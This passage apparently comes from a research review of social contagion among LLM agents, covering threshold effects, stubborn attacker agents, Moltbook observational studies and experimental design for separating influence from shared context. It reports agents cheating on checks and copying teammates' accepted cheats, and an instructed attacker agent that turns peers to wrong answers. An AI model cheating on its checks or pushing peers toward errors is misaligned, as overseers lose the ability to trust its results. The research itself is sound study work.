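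Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested both predictions in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They told an agent how many of its ten peers accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and measured how likely it was to accept the claim too. This probability followed an S-shaped curve as the number of accepting peers increased. With Mistral 7B, it reached 50% at about two peers for a plausible claim and ten for an implausible one. In networks of 30 agents running on a small Qwen model, the claim reached 67% of agents when the network was clustered and 43% when connections were mostly random.

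However, the threshold came partly from the instructions, which told the agent, "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". When the researchers made the agent credulous instead, it accepted the claim after a single peer did, and when they made it sceptical, it never accepted the claim. The network result shows what happens when agents have a threshold, but is weak evidence that they have one by default.

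Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, gave agents no such rule, although their prompt asked them to consider their peers' answers. They also found an S-shaped response to the share of peers who disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini changed its answer when only a minority did. Together with De Marzo and colleagues' results, this suggests that opinions spread by threshold contagion, at least when agents see a count or list of what others think.

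An S-shaped curve doesn't mean that agents treat the third supporter differently from the first. De Marzo and colleagues' equation is equivalent to

log odds of choosing A = 2β(m + h).

Each agent that moves from B to A therefore raises the log odds by the same amount. The first few barely change the probability because it starts close to zero. An agent that treated every peer as an equal piece of evidence would behave the same way.

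Cheating seems to spread from fewer sources, since a single accepted cheat was enough in Vaid's small teams. The number needed probably depends on how convincing each source is, and an opinion on a list comes with no reason to believe it.

### Stubborn minorities

Groups that have agreed can still change if some members refuse to go along. Flint Ashery and colleagues took populations that had settled on one name and added stubborn agents that always played the other. The share of stubborn agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B. Populations were easier to convert to the name their model favoured. Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned the less favoured name even without stubborn agents, so an experimenter who added some without running a control would have credited them with a change caused by shared bias.

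De Marzo and colleagues temporarily added stubborn agents to groups of ordinary ones. In one case, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 ordinary agents to the opinion their model was biased against, and the group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, where the bias was strong, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

Their equations also give the tipping point for the earlier example with β = 2 and h = 0.1. If all 50 agents start near agreement on A, 15 stubborn supporters of B are enough to move them to B, and they stay there after the 15 leave. Moving them back takes only six stubborn supporters of A, because the model is biased towards A.

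Banerjee and Moghaddas warn that a false consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. They added permanent believers to a group, then withdrew them, and everyone else kept the belief. This is good evidence that a consensus can outlast the pressure that created it, but they didn't add permanent opponents to find out how many it would take to break it.

A stubborn agent's position in the network can matter more than numbers. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had six agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one instructed to keep defending a wrong answer. They used only questions that all the other agents got right by the end of a run without the stubborn agent. The table shows the share of ordinary agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, averaged over six models.

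| Attacker's position | Agents turned to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Centre of a star, connected to everyone | 65% |
| Network in which everyone is connected | 33% |
| Edge of a star, connected only to the centre | 24% |

Given the baseline, the agents are unlikely to have made most of these errors without the attacker. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the attacker's effect, since a second run without the attacker would probably produce a few errors on the same questions.

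Abedini and colleagues modelled the discussions without a threshold. In their model, each agent's new belief is a weighted average of its initial belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. The model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the beliefs that agents reported. It can be consistent with the S-shaped curves, because a belief that changes gradually still produces a sudden switch when the agent has to pick one answer.

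The averaging model also shows when adding agents reduces an attacker's influence. Suppose each ordinary agent ends up giving half its weight to its own initial belief and splitting the other half equally among its neighbours. If everyone is connected, the attacker contributes 31% of the group's average final belief in a group of six, but 3% in a group of 60. If the attacker is instead at the centre of a star, the same increase in group size lowers its contribution only from 58% to 51%, because the other agents still hear only from the attacker. Many working systems have this star shape, with one agent coordinating the rest.

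Ordinary agents can help protect a group from shared bias if they are somewhat stubborn. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models each distort beliefs in their own way as agents communicate. In groups whose members readily adjusted to one another, lopsided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Groups whose members stayed anchored to their initial beliefs drifted much less, but this anchoring also makes it harder for agents to agree when agreement would be useful.

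## Moltbook and other systems observed as they run

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than two million registered agents within weeks. Researchers do not choose what each agent can see there, as they did in the naming game and the other group experiments. Using Moltbook's public data, some researchers have concluded that hostility spreads between agents, while others have concluded that the agents barely influence each other. Both groups had to compare agents without knowing what the agents' owners had told them to do.

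### What outsiders can and cannot see

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post in forums organised by topic, comment on one another's posts and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that an owner installs on a computer and connects to a language model such as Claude or GPT. At intervals, a scheduler called the heartbeat prompts the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and work through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

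Researchers can download posts, comments, votes and short public profiles. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that researchers cannot read the files in which owners set an agent's personality and habits, because those files stay on the owner's machine. The public data show who commented on a post but not who read it without commenting, so researchers mostly don't know which posts each agent has read.

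Agents on Moltbook may be less exposed to each other's posts than the volume of posts suggests. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. About 60% of posts received no comments. In 86% of the threads that had comments, no comment got a reply, and 91% of authors never commented in their own thread. If a study finds little influence on Moltbook, the agents may be hard to influence, or they may not read each other much.

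### Hostile posts and hostile comments

The main evidence that emotion spreads on Moltbook comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which collected a month of activity by 148,000 agents. A language model labelled posts and comments for sentiment, main emotion and conflict (open antagonism towards another agent). It labelled Reddit content in the same way for comparison. Agents expressed more joy and trust than people did, and less anger. Conflict was about equally common in posts on the two sites, but much more common in human comments than in agents' comments. Most hostile comments on Moltbook got no reply, and most of the replies to the others were neutral.

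Even so, hostile comments were more common after something hostile. The table shows the share of later comments that contained conflict.

| Earlier item | If the earlier item was calm | If the earlier item was hostile |
|---|---|---|
| The post | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| An early comment | 11.1% | 25.9% |

Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but they did not compare threads on the same topic. Some topics may provoke both the poster and the commenters, just as a faulty task can lead two agents to behave the same way without any contact. Ben chaabane and colleagues, who also studied replies on Moltbook, warn that reply links show association in conversation, not causation.

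By a rough calculation, broad topic could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted 2.5 million posts and comments into nine topics and rated how toxic they were. Insults and harassment made up 0.5% of the content about technology, 5.4% of abstract opinion and 35.6% of politics. If posts and comments each had their topic's rate and did not affect one another, the variance formula from the worked example would give a gap of about 4 percentage points between comments under toxic posts and comments under other posts. Feng and colleagues found a gap of 10 points for conflict, a slightly different measure. Narrower topics would explain more, since some political posts are far more provocative than others.

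Another weakness of comparing early and later comments is that the same agent may have written both. In 39.5% of threads with comments, one agent other than the thread's author wrote more than half of the comments. If a hostile agent comments first and keeps commenting, its first comment will predict the later ones even if no agent has influenced another. Counting only later comments by agents who did not write the early ones would remove this problem.

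Zerhoudi and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that toxic comments come mostly from the commenter's own habits, but their data support the association in *MoltNet*. Only 29.8% of toxic comments were under toxic posts, whereas 61.0% of safe comments were under safe posts. However, toxic content made up 3.1% of everything they rated, and safe content 39.2%. Toxic comments were therefore under toxic posts almost ten times as often as the overall share of toxic content would suggest, and safe comments were under safe posts only 1.6 times as often as the share of safe content would suggest. The data also show the limits of the association, since about 70% of toxic comments were under posts that were not toxic.

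Neither dataset separates the influence of other agents from the effect of the topic. Wang and colleagues' paired discussions on matching topics are still better evidence that hostility leads to more hostility.

### Votes and conversation partners

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence in agents' later posts and described the result as "interaction without influence". They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. The similarity of two posts is close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

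One test asked whether agents write more of what earns votes. The researchers divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and found the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 30% in each batch. They then calculated

net progress = (change in distance from low-scoring posts) − (change in distance from high-scoring posts),

where each change runs from the current batch to the next. A positive value means that the agent moved towards its successes and away from its failures. For comparison, they shuffled the scores within each batch and repeated the calculation. Real and shuffled scores gave almost the same results, centred on zero.

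The other test checked whether agents' posts became more like the posts they commented on. For each comment, the researchers measured how similar the agent's previous 20 posts and next 20 posts were to the post it had commented on. They did the same with a random post from that day, in case all the agents were reacting to the same news. Commenting on a post made no measurable difference to what the agent wrote next.

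These tests are stronger than the comparison of hostile and calm threads because they compare each agent with its own earlier writing, which holds constant any lasting trait, such as an owner's fixed instructions. But they could easily miss brief influence. If a conversation raised the similarity of only the agent's next post, by 0.1, the average over 20 posts would rise by just 0.005. The partner test also leaves out the agent's comments, where a reaction to a partner would most likely appear. The voting test has little variation in scores to use, since more than half of posts get no upvotes and the best and worst posts in a batch may have nearly the same score.

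The results therefore count against large, lasting changes. *Got a Secret?* (2026) similarly argues that a community's norms can influence agents while the norms are in their context, without the agents internalising them. Vaid's experiments fit this, since most of the effect of seeing a cheat disappeared when a new agent took over with only notes.

Feng and colleagues reported a lasting response to votes. Among 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less like their public profile after their most upvoted post than before it, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They ran no shuffled comparison, however, and agents were drifting away from their profiles anyway, even during their first week.

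A shared event may also have contributed. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts containing commands to create and trade digital tokens, 96% of that day's total. If an agent had its most popular post before that day and then joined in the token posting, the votes on that post would seem to have changed its behaviour. Li, Li and Zhou's data end on 8 February, so the surge on 9 February could not have affected their tests.

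The token craze produced huge numbers of near-identical posts on one day, which could be contagion between agents or the result of many owners acting on the same tip. Tokens can be worth money to owners, and an owner can tell an agent to create them or write a script that does. The posts would look the same in both cases.

The complaints that followed are better evidence of influence. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the tokens in forums devoted to other subjects, of which 305 were complaints. One agent wrote that every other post was token spam. An agent could start creating tokens without seeing another agent do so, but it is unlikely to write such a complaint without having seen the spam or read about it. The complaint is a reaction to other agents' conduct, though not a copy of it.

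### Forums whose members grow alike

Even if agents rarely change each other, their forums can develop distinct styles. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers 42 active forums over about 18 weeks, with 377,018 posts from 46,258 agents. On average, posts within a forum became slightly more similar while the platform as a whole became more varied. After correction for the number of tests, posts had become significantly more similar in 12 forums and significantly more varied in eight.

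If members gradually adapted to their forum, the agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks should have converged most. In most of the 31 forums with enough of these agents, they did not converge at all, and they showed no significant convergence in any of the forums that had converged overall.

Posts on a forum can become more similar when its membership changes, even if no agent changes how it writes. Suppose a forum has two kinds of agent, and posts have a similarity of 0.6 within a kind and 0.2 between kinds. With equal numbers of each, the average similarity is 0.40. If one kind grows to three quarters of the forum, the average rises to 0.45.

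Li, Han and colleagues report two sources of such a shift. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the typical content of the forum they joined, compared with 0.34 for a random other forum. Agents whose posts were closer to the forum's typical content stayed active for 3.69 weeks, compared with 3.40 for those whose posts were further from it.

The difference in staying time is about two days. The conforming half of the agents also posted more often, 8.1 times a week against 6.8. Multiplying the averages suggests that they wrote about 56% of the posts, which is too small an advantage to make a forum much more uniform. Even this advantage may be inflated, because the researchers compared each post with all the others in its forum that week, including the same agent's. A prolific agent therefore pulls the forum's typical content towards its own style and looks more conforming.

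Conforming posts received higher vote scores, but the estimated effect is small. A post 0.13 closer to its forum's typical content, the same size as the newcomers' difference, scores only about 4% higher, counting from one.

### Does similarity on arrival rule out influence?

The case for attraction rests mainly on newcomers' first posts, but these may already reflect the forum's influence. The heartbeat checklist has agents read the feed before they post, and a language model can pick up a thread's subject, tone and format as soon as the text is in its context window.

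Fast adaptation would also explain why long-standing members did not converge. If an agent adapts completely before its first post, we would not expect it to become more similar later. The test of long-standing members is good evidence against adaptation over weeks, but it cannot detect adaptation that takes minutes.

A simpler problem with the comparison to a random forum is that agents probably choose a forum to suit each post's topic. A post about software security will resemble others in the security forum more than it resembles a post on philosophy, but that doesn't show that the agent and the forum had compatible styles to begin with.

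Li, Han and colleagues used agents' public descriptions to try to rule out one version of this. The descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' similarity to the forum, and first posts were closer to the forum than descriptions were, by 0.108 on average. The researchers conclude that agents choose compatible forums for reasons that don't appear in their descriptions. But agents would produce the same result if they read the forum and imitated it, or if their posts simply resembled other posts more than profiles, as posts tend to do.

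Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a forum matching the topic of their profile, which makes selection by interest look less likely. Hidden instructions might still guide agents' choices, and Li, Han and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine system prompts.

A better test would use posts that an agent wrote elsewhere before it had read anything in its new forum. If those posts already resembled the forum's, selection would be the more likely explanation. If the resemblance began only with the agent's first post in the forum, the agent probably adapted. The test could include few agents, since about 86% of those in the *MoltNet* data were active in only one forum. On present evidence, the forums' styles could come from selection, rapid adaptation or both.

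### What the agents remember

How much an agent can adapt over weeks depends on whether it remembers what it read, and studies disagree on whether Moltbook's agents do. Li, Han and colleagues write that the agents do not appear to remember their own past, and Zerhoudi and colleagues say that nothing persists between sessions. Li, Li and Zhou list memory as one of the features that set Moltbook's agents apart from those on earlier platforms. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) says that the agents have lasting memory but do not save what they read on Moltbook, so each visit is like the first.

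According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, an agent keeps long-term facts and preferences in one file, which the program loads at the start of a session, and daily notes in others. Before the program shortens a long conversation to save space, it prompts the agent to write down anything important. OpenClaw's documentation also states that each heartbeat runs in the agent's main session by default, so something an agent read on one visit may still be in its context on the next.

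These files may not work well. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) used the same software and found memory between sessions "fairly unreliable". In the version tested, the program loaded the long-term file only in private sessions, and agents saw their daily notes only if they followed an instruction to open them. Owners can also change the settings, and the developers have been revising the memory system.

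It is therefore wrong to say in general that these agents have no lasting memory. They could save memories of Moltbook, but outside observers don't know how many did. This makes the lack of convergence among long-standing members harder to interpret, because the agents may have remembered their forum and kept their own style, or they may have forgotten it between visits.

A forum can also preserve agents' influence on each other after they have forgotten it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* compares the stream of posts to an external memory that agents constantly read and rewrite. If agent A's post affects agent B, and B's post affects agent C the next day, A's influence has lasted even if A and B remember nothing. Tests that follow individual agents would miss this lasting influence.

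### One checklist for everyone

Moltbook's agents all fetch the same instructions, a shared cause of their behaviour that outsiders can partly observe. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of these files, found six changes during their study, and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each change.

The clearest case came around 1 March, when new instructions told agents not to post just because some time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%. An observer who did not know about the change might have thought that silence was spreading from agent to agent. The comparison covers only four days under the new instructions, but they would be expected to reduce posting.

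Other changes are harder to interpret because something else happened at the same time. After a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum, the number of promotional posts there fell by 83%. But their share of the forum's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means total posting there fell by about 80%. The end of the token craze probably caused most of the drop. Limits on new agents took effect on 8 February, and newcomers' average activity on their first day fell by 88%. But the craze peaked the next day, and nearly three times as many agents joined after the limits as before. The later newcomers may have been a different kind of account.

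The files can also create lasting similarities. The main forum held 63% of all posts and was the only one named in the instructions' examples. Agents called their owners "my human", a phrase that came from a line in the instructions suggesting that agents share something they had helped their human with. The phrase spread widely enough to attract attention as a sign of an emerging culture.

### People behind the agents

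Owners are another shared cause of agents' behaviour, and outsiders can't see their instructions. If an owner tells two agents to praise the same product, their posts will match, and the second to post will seem to have copied the first. The same can happen when unrelated owners read the same headline and ask their agents to write about it.

People certainly intervened on Moltbook. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li reports that security researchers found the platform's database unprotected, so for a time anyone could post as any agent. They also found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly all of the 106,916 owner accounts linked to profiles on the site controlled one agent each, but their data cover far fewer agents, and one person can hold several accounts.

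Ning Li tried to measure how many agents people were steering. Li reasoned that an agent following its heartbeat posts at regular intervals, and that a person who prompts it disturbs the rhythm. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Li classed agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a result above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and the rest unclear.

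Irregular timing is a poor sign of a human, however. An agent that wakes every four hours may decide not to post. If it posts with probability q each time, the measure is

√(1 − q),

so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits. The platform also went offline for what Li reports as 44 hours. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the rest of the fortnight, with one 48-hour gap, would score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation left out the gap. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing, in posts and comments combined, for 99 of the 100 most active agents. One of these had a typical gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could produce.

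Li relies on the shutdown to validate the method. All agents needed new credentials afterwards, and 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, which fits the idea that attentive owners brought their agents back first. But Li also reports a high share of regular agents in the days after the restart and says they resumed before people did, which contradicts the first explanation. The dates are uncertain too, since the times given for the shutdown are about 68 hours apart, and two other datasets show heavy activity on 2 February, when the platform was supposedly offline.

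The best-known claim in the study is that no viral topic began with a clearly autonomous agent. The topics included AI consciousness, hostility to humans and a mock religion about crustaceans. Li could classify the timing of the first author for only four of the six topics. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four authors would include no autonomous agents about half the time, so this is very weak evidence. All six topics became less common after the restart, which could mean owners had stopped promoting them or the novelty had worn off.

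The evidence for coordinated accounts is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in part of Ning Li's data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. A single operator is a much more likely explanation for this timing than influence between agents. Two of the four accounts also wrote about 18% of the comments in Li, Li and Zhou's data, so studies may partly measure human steering even when they do not examine it.

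The share of steered agents on Moltbook is therefore unknown. Even a small share can create false signs of contagion, because a few owners can produce a lot of matching content. Steering can also hide real influence, for example if an owner's script keeps an agent on one subject regardless of what it reads.

### Cheating and reporting in a research swarm

Unlike the agents on Moltbook, the research agents at Google DeepMind that Constantin describes worked on tasks for one organisation. Some cheated, and others reported them. The operator of such a system can keep records that outsiders studying Moltbook lack, including each agent's instructions and a log of the files it opened. The log can be used to check whether an agent had seen an example of cheating before it cheated.

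An agent's accurate report of a particular cheat is good evidence that another agent's conduct affected it, because it must have seen the cheat or heard about it. Further cheating by a second agent is weaker evidence, because both agents may have found the same flaw in the same check, as happened in Vaid's teams. Even a log showing that the second agent had read the first one's cheat wouldn't establish that reading it led the second agent to cheat.

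A single case can show that some agents will report others even when no experimenter planted the cheat, but not how often they would do so or whether fewer agents would have cheated if the first had been honest.

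## How to design an experiment that separates contagion from shared context

AI agents are easy to copy, reset, rerun and assign to partners at random, so researchers can learn much more about how one agent would have behaved if another had acted differently by running experiments than by reading logs.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, started all their agents as copies that differed at most in a private briefing. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, also branched their runs. They had twenty-five agents each write an opening statement on a contested topic and reused those statements in every version of the discussion, so any difference between versions had to arise after the opening statements.

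Branching comes close to showing how B acts with and without A's misbehaviour. But a model's output is normally partly random, so two copies can respond differently to the same text, and the experimenter still has to average over many runs.

The versions should also run at the same time on the same release of the model. In one of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, the DeepSeek agents that talked to each other ran under a different model name from those that did not, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. A change of model could therefore be mistaken for an effect of talking.

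### Random partners and random exposure

*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents choosing their own contacts first connected with others who expressed gender in a similar way. They measurably adjusted to the accounts they followed only later, between weeks 33 and 48. Assigning partners at random removes this selection, because similar agents then meet no more often than by chance.

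Randomly paired agents can still share a context, such as the same outside events. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (Taylor and Eckles, 2017) lists such events, along with homophily, as a source of bias. In the worked example of faulty and sound tasks, random pairing would leave the misleading gap unchanged because both agents in a pair would still get the same task.

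The experimenter therefore has to randomise exposure. Suppose a coin toss decides whether B sees a cheat or an honest solution, regardless of what A did on this task. Faulty tasks are then equally common in both groups, so if seeing the cheat has no effect, B misbehaves 32.5% of the time in each.

Random pairing alone is enough to test a narrower question, such as whether B behaves worse with a partner that cheated on earlier, unrelated tasks. But this test measures the effect of everything about the partner, not just the conduct B saw.

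### Controls and what they rule out

Randomised exposure shows that something in the exposure mattered. Further controls help to show what it was, and whether the comparison was fair.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Solo baseline | Lets the same agent work for as many turns without a partner | Agents change by themselves during a long task |
| Muted channel | Lets agents write and act but not perceive each other | The task, setting or model made them alike |
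| Text without an author | Shows the same text with no sign that an agent wrote it | The content matters, whoever it came from |
| Replayed messages | Shows messages that agents wrote in another run | Both agents reacted to the same event, or to each other |
| Matched instructions | Keeps every sentence the same except the one under test | Other wording in the prompt caused the change |
| Partner on a different model | Changes the model that the partner runs on | The effect depends on quirks that copies share |
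| Fresh agent with notes | Replaces the exposed agent and passes on only its notes | The agent is repeating its own earlier conduct |
| Outcome that cannot spread | Looks for an effect where there should be none | The groups already differed, or the measure is biased |

The solo baseline matters because agents change a lot on their own. In Fadel and colleagues' discussions, the variance of opinions averaged 0.573 at the start. After ten rounds it had fallen to 0.113 in groups and to 0.324 among agents that saw only their own earlier replies, so about 54% of the fall in groups happened without any interaction. Nearly all of the solo change came in the second round, probably because the opening prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to an assigned opinion and later prompts did not. The rest of the fall is good evidence of influence, since groups ended with less varied opinions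 than the matching solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons.

The solo agent also needs as many turns as the others. Zheng and colleagues gave eight agents private briefings about how to divide a budget and let them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, the agents answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The table shows the average change in their answers, summed over five traits, each scored from 1 to 5.

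| What happened between the questionnaires | Community grant | Workplace budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 30 rounds of reasoning alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| 30 rounds of conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Reasoning alone produced at least three quarters of the roughly 0.92 gap that Zheng and colleagues emphasise between the first and last rows, and the remaining differences of 0.23 and 0.20 could be chance. Even the changes in the first row came only from random variation in the answers, and they vanished when the researchers set the model to answer without randomness. The questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of contagion. The agents' wording is somewhat better evidence, because it grew more similar within groups that talked but not among agents that reasoned alone, though some of that similarity is just shared vocabulary from the conversation.

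In a short exchange, a neutral follow-up serves the same purpose as a solo baseline. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) used a control message that asked the agent to confirm or revise its estimate without disagreeing with it, which measures how often an agent changes its answer just because it is asked again. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) used a similar control and also sent the same number in messages of different length and confidence, to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the peer's estimate.

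Muting a channel, as Durupinar did in the standing crowd, removes everything it carried, which can exaggerate the effect of the one thing under study. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents cheated in 14% of cases after seeing honest code from six teammates fail, and in none when the record was empty. Comparing a record that contains a cheat with an empty one would therefore mix the effect of the cheat with the effect of seeing any teammates' work. A fairer control fills the channel with ordinary messages of similar length.

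Removing the attribution to a teammate tests how contagion works more than whether it happens. Among Vaid's lone agents, seeing an unattributed cheat raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and saying that an accepted teammate had written it made no further difference. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat attributed to a teammate, but 72 of 84 also copied it when the record described it as their own earlier attempt. The content of the cheat therefore accounted for most of the copying. In a real team this would still be contagion, because the code would not be there if a teammate hadn't written it.

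Replaying messages that A wrote in another run lets A influence B but prevents B, or anything else in B's run, from influencing A. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) used scripted peers and only one live model for this reason, although this design cannot show how a live group develops. Real messages are safer to use than invented ones, because Vaid's agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

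Each group should get exactly the same instructions, because a single sentence can change the result, as the acceptance sentence did in Vaid's teams. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that one sentence describing a persona could remove, weaken or reverse a psychological effect in agents. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the classic experiment, so a study of panic should not mention panic in its instructions.

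If exposure is random, an experiment can show contagion without a partner on a different model, because the shared model is then the same in both groups. Using a different model tests whether the effect extends beyond copies of one model. *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports that conformity depends on the peers' identity, so the experimenter should vary the partner's model independently of the name that B sees.

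Vaid replaced the exposed agent with a fresh one for the second problem. This removes the agent's own history of cheating, but it also removes most other traces of the exposure.

An experiment can test for false signs of contagion by measuring an outcome that cannot spread, as critics of the human network studies did with height and acne. With agents, a better outcome to use is what they did before the exposure. If those actions differ between the groups, something is wrong with the randomisation or the software.

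### When one agent's treatment reaches another

Most experiments assume that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Interference is the subject of a contagion study, and it can spoil an ordinary randomised comparison.

Suppose reading a planted cheat raises an agent's rate of cheating from 10% to 90%, and the experimenter shows it to half the members of each team. The other half then read their teammates' submissions and cheat 60% of the time. Comparing the two halves gives an effect of 30 percentage points, although the actual effect on the exposed agents was 80.

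In general, agent i's outcome is Yᵢ(z), where z lists the treatment of every agent. In a network of 256 agents who each either cheat on instruction or do not, z can take 2²⁵⁶ values, about 10⁷⁷. No experiment can compare them all, so researchers use an exposure mapping, a rule that reduces the list to the part that matters for one agent. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (2026) gives a common example:

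hᵢ(z) = (zᵢ, number of i's neighbours with zⱼ = 1).

This leaves 14 possible exposures for an agent with six neighbours, because its own treatment has two values and the number of treated neighbours has seven (0 to 6).

The mapping assumes that it doesn't matter which neighbours received the treatment or what happened to agents further away. Both assumptions can fail. The mapping would count an accepted cheat and a rejected one equally, although Vaid's agents responded to them differently. Distant agents can also influence an agent through its neighbour after another round.

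*Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) warns that nobody knows the right mapping for certain before an experiment starts, and the earlier paper argues that data cannot confirm one afterwards. Experiments on agents have an advantage because the software controls what enters each agent's context window. The experimenter can therefore build the mapping into the system by limiting what each agent can read.

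The usual remedy for interference is to randomise by cluster, so that everyone in a connected group gets the same treatment. In the example, half the teams would see the planted cheat, and no agent on the other teams would read their work.

Dividing one large network into clusters is harder, because some connections cross the boundaries. In a network like Vaid's, a 16 by 16 grid in which each agent has six neighbours, blocks of 4 by 4 give 16 clusters, but only 4 of the 16 agents in each block have all their neighbours inside it. Blocks of 8 by 8 raise this to 36 of 64 but leave only four clusters to randomise. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) uses these interior members. With AI agents, running many separate teams is usually simpler.

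### Count runs, not agents

Agents in one run share a history, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this pseudoreplication and recommends reducing each independent run to one number before comparing groups.

The size of the problem depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how much more alike two agents from the same run are than two agents from different runs. With m agents in each run, the design effect is

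1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the total number of agents by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent agents, as in Ogburn's formula for connected people. The table shows the result for 20 runs of 24 agents (480 in total).

| Correlation within a run (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 480 |
| 0.034 | 1.78 | 269 |
| 0.129 | 3.97 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 38 |
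| 1 | 24 | 20 |

The values 0.034 and 0.129 come from Zheng and colleagues' questionnaire. At 0.129, confidence intervals should be twice as wide as those calculated by treating all 480 agents as independent. Doubling the agents in each run to 48 raises the equivalent number of independent agents only from 121 to 136, while doubling the number of runs raises it to 242.

A high correlation is not itself evidence of contagion. The figure of 0.129 comes from agents that never interacted, and one group that did interact had a correlation slightly below zero. Each estimate comes from five to eight runs, so chance could explain much of the variation. Correlation should be higher in a study of panic than in a personality questionnaire, because the final level of panic in Durupinar's longer evacuation varied widely from run to run.

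Corrections for clustering are unreliable with few runs. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, and says that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the group labels of whole runs and counting how often a difference at least as large as the observed one appears. It still needs enough runs, because with three in each group there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10.

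Repeated runs also help avoid mistaking a chance result for a real effect. *Memory Contagion* (2026) reports that a bias towards authority passed through agents' memory in a single run, but the effect was zero in all 15 controlled runs that followed. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran its simulated forum 30 times with different random seeds to distinguish lasting patterns from chance variation in a single run.

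### Judges that share the bias

Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an agent sounds frightened or has cheated. If the judge runs on the same model as the agents, it may miss the same things they do. Random errors in its judgments mostly make an effect harder to detect, but errors that depend on the agents' exposure can produce a false effect.

Suppose 20% of messages are truly panicked, whether or not the agent writing them was exposed to an alarmed colleague. The judge flags all of these, but it also wrongly flags 25% of calm messages that quote the colleague and 5% of other calm messages. If half the calm messages in the exposed group contain such a quotation, the judge flags 32% of messages in that group and 24% in the other, a difference of 8 points that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

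To reduce this risk, the experimenter can remove names and quotations, shuffle the messages, and have a judge on a different model score each one without a group label. Fadel and colleagues used a separate model that saw only the topic and one text at a time. On a seven-point scale, its ratings of 1,473 texts matched one author's labels exactly in 61.8% of cases and were within one point in 92.5%. Agreement was lower on abortion and for agents running on Qwen. The same model also helped to steer the discussion in two of the strategies they tested for preserving disagreement, so those strategies may have gained partly by fitting how that model scores texts.

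*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) studied whether judges' preferences spread. Three agents each had weights for five styles of answering, such as working step by step or citing evidence. Another agent chose the better of two answers, and the program then raised the winning style's weight by 8% and lowered the losing style's by 4%. Liu measured contagion by how far an agent's weights moved over 20 rounds.

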